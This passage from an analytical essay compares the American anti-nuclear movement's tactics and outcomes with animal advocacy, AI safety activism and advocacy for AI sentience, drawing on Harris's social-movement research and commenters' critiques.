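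The South had many proposed reactors and relatively little protest, yet the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility there, cancelled eight reactors between 1982 and 1984 as its forecasts of demand fell. Weak demand and expensive credit seem to have been enough to end the boom in orders. Opponents probably had more influence afterward, by making struggling projects slower and more expensive to finish and by helping to write the rules for later projects.

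### How lasting was the result?

No new US reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. The politics have since changed a great deal. PG&E agreed in 2016 to close Diablo Canyon, but in 2022 California's heavily Democratic legislature voted almost unanimously to keep it open, against the wishes of the state's environmental groups. The Breakthrough Institute attributes such reversals to concern about climate change, energy shortages after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and complacency among opponents who were used to winning.

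Public opinion has moved in the same direction. Gallup found in 2025 that 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, close to its record high. Pew found that 59% wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. But a Harris poll from August 1975 is a reason not to rely too heavily on these numbers, since it found 63% in favour of expanding nuclear power when the industry was already in serious trouble.

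Companies are now trying to reopen closed plants. In 2025 the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut in 2022, to return to operating status. Constellation plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, and sell the power to Microsoft. State bans are also weakening. Illinois enacted laws to end its moratorium for small reactors in 2023 and for large ones in January 2026. California's moratorium was still in force in 2025, although the state had chosen to keep its existing reactors running.

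New construction has been harder to revive. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and the Tennessee Valley Authority applied that month to build a small one. But the last two large US reactors, finished at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, even without protests on the scale of those at Seabrook.

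## Lessons on protest, expert allies and opposing a technology

Harris's 2021 synthesis contains Sentience Institute's most general advice on campaigning, and four of its findings are relevant to disputes like the one over American reactors. Harris found that change is more likely when credible professionals argue for it before a movement recruits the general public. Legislatures sometimes change the law without public support. A lot of public attention to an issue may make a law harder to pass. And the American movements against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights seem to have suffered from sometimes concentrating on lawsuits.

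The comparisons with American reactors that follow are an addition to Harris's work and not part of it.

### How Harris reached the findings

The synthesis rests partly on Spearman correlations between Harris's own rough scores for about ten movements on 43 metrics. Harris tested only some of the 903 possible pairs of metrics and left out a few significant correlations that looked especially misleading. The published correlations are therefore a selection, though leaving some out may have been good judgement.

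In the comments, Michael St Jules asked whether Harris had adjusted for running so many tests. Harris had not, and called the analysis exploratory. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the threshold becomes 0.125%, and a correlation across ten movements would have to reach nearly 0.9 to pass. St Jules thought that probably none of Harris's correlations would pass.

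Harris found that the movements that relied more on corporate campaigns had less success. But St Jules noted that the successful examples, antislavery and children's rights, seem older than the anti-abortion and Fair Trade movements. Companies may have been less important targets for the older movements. Harris agreed, and the correlation had changed their view of corporate campaigns only a little.

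The four findings above come from comparing the case studies, not from these statistics, and that method has different weaknesses. For example, part of the evidence for putting professionals first is that members of parliament led the British antislavery committee, and some of the earliest advocacy by allies of enslaved people went through the courts, before the movement turned to mobilising the public. The American Anti-Slavery Society went straight to mass persuasion and won little. But slavery was the basis of the economy in much of the United States, whereas most people enslaved under British rule lived in distant colonies, so the British might have won first even with worse tactics.

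Harris's comparison of two American campaigns against the death penalty is better, because the country and the cause stay the same. Early in the twentieth century, campaigners began with grassroots efforts in the states and later turned to litigation, which won only a temporary victory. The more recent push for moratoriums began with European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, and did fairly well. But the two campaigns were decades apart, and much else about American politics changed in between.

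### Experts and lawsuits

The order of events in the nuclear case fits the advice about professionals reasonably well. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the Atomic Energy Commission over emergency cooling in 1972, four years before the Clamshell Alliance formed. When crowds arrived at Seabrook, reporters already knew that serious physicists had doubts about reactor safety.

It is much harder to say that the order of events mattered. The experts won a modest tightening of one rule, and reactor orders had collapsed, mainly for economic reasons, before the mass protests began. Residents had also stopped the Bodega Bay plant years earlier with a local campaign, helped at the end by the government's own staff. In both disputes, doubts inside the agency did at least as much damage as outside experts. An advocate for artificial sentience might conclude that a few worried researchers at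 an AI company would help more than a long list of outside signatories, though two disputes are weak evidence.

Harris's point about litigation looks stronger. Both reactors at Calvert Cliffs opened despite the opponents' court victory over the plant, and the opponents' most durable win in court, in 1983, upheld a law that California's legislature had already passed. The 1983 case also fits a lesson Harris took from the anti-abortion movement, that advocates who push through a controversial law may have to defend it in court. Opponents of nuclear power never relied on lawsuits alone, so their case can't show what doing so would have achieved.

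### Public support and attention

California is a weak example of a law passing without public support. Its legislators restricted new reactors shortly before voters rejected Proposition 15, but that measure could have closed working plants, so voters may have opposed it and still supported the milder law.

Harris attached two conditions to the advice about bypassing public opinion. Unpopular laws are easier to introduce where voters can't easily force a ballot, and politicians pay less attention to the public on technical questions than on moral ones. California met only the second condition. Its law was about waste disposal, a technical question, but the state had ballot measures, and the threat of one may well have pushed legislators to act. A ban on factory farming would be a moral question, so California's example is less encouraging for animal advocates than it seems.

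James Özden, who worked on strategy at the protest group Animal Rebellion, made a similar objection in the comments on the synthesis. Özden worried that bypassing the public would win early technical fights but leave the movement struggling with big moral ones, such as ending factory farming. Özden also thought that Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, had shifted British opinion substantially for about £500,000, which would make public support fairly cheap to win.

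Harris replied that advocates could probably win the larger steps anyway, because opinion often follows policy. For instance, the public tends to move towards the US Supreme Court's position after it decides a case. Harris also cited contrary evidence from the political scientist James Stimson, who found that the public's general preference for more or less government action sometimes moves against the direction of policy. A movement that wins a radical law without being ready to defend it could also end up worse off. Harris could see a case for trying the approach on lower-stakes or more technical issues first. In Extinction Rebellion's case, concern about the climate was already rising, and changes in attitude tend to fade without repeated exposure.

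The nuclear record gives Özden some support, because decades of state moratoriums and very little construction did not turn Americans permanently against reactors. Climate change and energy prices explain some of the recovery in public support, so the record can't settle whether opinion follows policy, but it does suggest that advocates shouldn't count on a law to change opinion. California's restriction does show, though, that a law can last for decades without a mass movement behind it. One of Harris's own correlations also supports Özden's view, since the more successful movements spent more on education and changing attitudes, although Harris suspected that such work might help mainly by mobilising supporters.

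The finding about salience fits the nuclear case worst. Harris called the evidence for it weak and found the wider research on lobbying mixed. The Three Mile Island accident took up about 40% of evening news on American television in the first week. Support for building more plants fell from around 60% to around 45%, and regulators imposed a long list of new requirements. Most of these requirements came from an agency rather than a legislature, so they don't directly contradict Harris, but California's legislators passed their law during a statewide ballot campaign.

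I think public attention helps whichever side gains from delay and caution. Harris came close to saying this in the exchange with Özden, pointing out that public attention had led to regulation that hurt the companies selling genetically modified crops. Opponents of a new factory farm are on that side, as the reactors' opponents were. But Harris's warning could still hold for advocates who need a legislature to do something new and unpopular, since delay works against them.

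### Raising the price

St Jules also argued that welfare reforms make animal products more expensive, which helps substitutes compete. Harris replied that other movements have done something similar, since clinic regulations make abortion more expensive and restrictions on lethal injection raise the cost of executions. St Jules thought cost mattered much less in those cases because people's views on abortion and execution are mostly ethical, whereas many people would switch to a meat substitute that cost the same as meat.

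Nuclear power is a good example of St Jules's point. Utilities wanted cheap, reliable electricity and had no moral attachment to fission. Opponents who delayed a reactor raised its cost without having to convince the utility of anything.

However, a buyer who gives up one product may choose a worse one. Many American utilities went on burning coal. Someone who gives up beef because of its price may eat chicken, and it takes far more chickens than cattle to produce the same amount of meat. Animal advocates who want to use this tactic should first work out what people will buy instead.

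### Residents and allies

Harris's criteria for comparability help to show how far any of this transfers. Harris lists nine features that make a past movement more or less like the ones Sentience Institute wants to help. These four matter most here:

| | Opponents of US reactors | Farmed animal advocates | Advocates for artificial sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would benefit? | Mainly people near a site, and electricity customers | Animals | AI systems, if they are sentient |
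| Do they lead the campaign? | Often | No | No |
| Is it tied to a place? | Largely | Only in fights over particular farms | No |
| Does it defend the status quo? | Yes, until a plant opens | No | Depends on the aim |

The movement does better on some of the other criteria, since it is fairly recent and took place in the United States, where much of the money for farmed animal advocacy is spent. But Harris considers it very important who leads a campaign, and uses Extinction Rebellion as a warning. Its co-founder Roger Hallam cited the American civil rights movement and Indian independence as proof that disruptive protest works, and another chapter of the group's handbook cited the suffragettes. People in those movements were fighting for their own rights, whereas Extinction Rebellion is mostly made up of allies. After three years it had arguably met one of its three demands, and Harris offers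 its reliance on allies as only one possible explanation.

The residents of Bodega Bay were closer to the suffragettes than to Extinction Rebellion. They would have lived beside the reactor, so they had a reason to keep opposing it for six years. People in that position can also vote against the officials involved, testify about their own lives and apply to become intervenors in a licensing hearing. Hens can do none of these things, and their human allies can drop the cause when they get tired or another seems more urgent.

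Allies can also bargain away interests that aren't their own. The Sierra Club accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon in return for saving Nipomo Dunes. Members who disliked the deal could complain or leave, but hens couldn't object if an animal charity dropped its opposition to a new farm in exchange for larger cages.

Local opposition can stop many farms without helping many animals, unless it stops them nearly everywhere or makes the whole industry more expensive. A resident who objects to a nearby reactor is satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else, but hens are no better off when their shed is built in the next county.

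The closest current parallel is the opposition to data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, treats the passage of a statewide moratorium in New York as a sign of how quickly this movement is winning in both Democratic and Republican areas. *The Anti-Nuclear Playbook Comes for Data Centers* (2026), a guest post on Watts Up With That? (a blog hostile to mainstream climate science), accuses the campaign of copying the fear-driven methods of the 1970s. Residents who block a local data centre may slow AI down a little, but they aren't acting on behalf of the AI.

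### Stopping a technology or protecting someone

Opponents of nuclear power wanted fewer reactors and were not trying to protect anything the technology created. Advocates can therefore learn something from the case about stopping a technology, but very little about winning protection for beings that a technology creates.

Protecting farmed animals and opposing intensive farming often go together, since a ban on cages both protects hens and makes intensive farming less profitable. With AI, the two aims require different campaigns. A campaign to prevent sentient AI from being built would defend the status quo, as the campaign at Bodega Bay did. Protecting sentient AI that already exists would mean asking for something unprecedented, and would probably require help from the companies that anti-AI protesters treat as opponents.

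Work on AI welfare in 2025 was mostly of this cooperative kind. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an outside research group, Eleos AI, assess a model's welfare and introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act also names risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider. Confrontational protest, such as occupying Anthropic's offices, would have been an unlikely way to get these measures. However, a company that studies its own products' welfare has an interest in the answer, and the Atomic Energy Commission's attempt to keep quiet about its cooling tests is a good reason to involve outside researchers.

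### The nuclear precedent in AI activism

People who want to slow AI down have used the nuclear case more directly. *Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates how much past protests against technologies raised the probability of the outcome the protesters wanted. The estimate is 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's phase-out of nuclear power between 2011 and 2023, and 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s.

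These numbers are educated guesses. The author spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests. The list has no estimate for American reactors, and the German figure shouldn't stand in for one. Germany's Greens had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement and had served in government, while American opponents had no comparable party. Germany's final decision also followed the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

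Others look to Three Mile Island as a model for a "warning shot", an AI accident that does visible damage short of catastrophe. They argue, much as Mohorčich does, that the public's reaction depended less on the harm done than on what people already believed. An accident at an army reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961 and had far less effect. They conclude that campaigners should find allies and prepare specific policies before an accident happens. This advice is sensible, but it rests on one accident, and American reactor orders had mostly stopped well before it. An accident in a booming, well-funded industry might change much less.

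Some people use nuclear power as a model for regulation instead. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before companies release their most advanced models. Hindmon and Bracken (2026), in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, discussed the same comparison on a public radio programme. This kind of regulation is close to what Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall asked for in the 1972 hearings, and quite far from what the Clamshell Alliance wanted.

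The AI safety movement has so far followed roughly the order that Harris recommends. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how it has worked behind the scenes, through jobs at AI companies and in government. The article followed a threat, reportedly from a senior member of the protest group Stop AI, that put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, condemned violence. The Clamshell Alliance split over cutting a fence, so a movement that recruits the public probably needs to settle its rules on such tactics early. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* nevertheless argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

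### Harris's later advice

Harris (2023) recommended in *Corporate campaigns work* that AI safety groups copy the animal movement's pressure on companies. Lewis Bollard, who directed farm animal grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies, 88% of those whose deadlines had passed, had kept their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. Harris still thought credible experts were the best place to start. AI safety already had such experts and a few small protest groups, but it lacked organisations in between, with permanent staff who keep up pressure on particular companies and are willing to confront them.

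Tyler Johnston, who had just left corporate campaigning at The Humane League, an animal charity, replied that companies give in to a campaign when fighting it would cost more than meeting its demands. Switching to cage-free eggs costs a food company a limited and predictable amount. Falling behind in AI could cost a technology company an almost unlimited amount, so a campaign would need to do far more damage to succeed. Harris suggested choosing targets with more to lose, such as Microsoft, because a campaign over its chatbot could hurt sales of its other products.

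The nuclear record mostly supports Johnston, since protests alone rarely made utilities give up a reactor they had already spent money on. Johnston also complained that AI campaigners had few specific demands, because nobody had yet agreed on what an outside audit of a model should involve. Ford and Kendall had an easier job because they could argue over a maximum temperature in a published rule.

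By 2025 Harris was more worried that time was short. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) argues that AI capable of drastically changing the world's economy and politics could arrive by about 2030, and that animal advocates would be wrong to carry on as usual. They could instead concentrate on quick results, build up skills and savings, try to make AI systems care about animals, or prepare for the changes AI will bring. For instance, preventing bans on cultivated meat would help if AI later makes it cheap. Harris refers readers to Sentience Institute's technology studies on this point.

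Harris treats AI welfare and AI safety as two further options. For AI welfare, Harris recommends careful, research-led communication, because the field is young and clumsy advocacy could easily backfire. For AI safety, Harris thinks animal campaigners could use their experience of corporate campaigns or join grassroots groups such as PauseAI.

A month earlier, Lizka and West (2025) had tentatively concluded in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that radical changes to the animal movement were not yet warranted. They thought some of the ideas were promising but needed more research. They spent about two days on the review and asked readers not to give it much weight.

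If Harris is right about the timing, the 2021 advice to build a credible professional movement before recruiting the public is harder to follow. Eighteen years passed between the announcement of the Bodega Bay reactor and the first occupation at Seabrook. Advocates for artificial sentience may have to do both at once.
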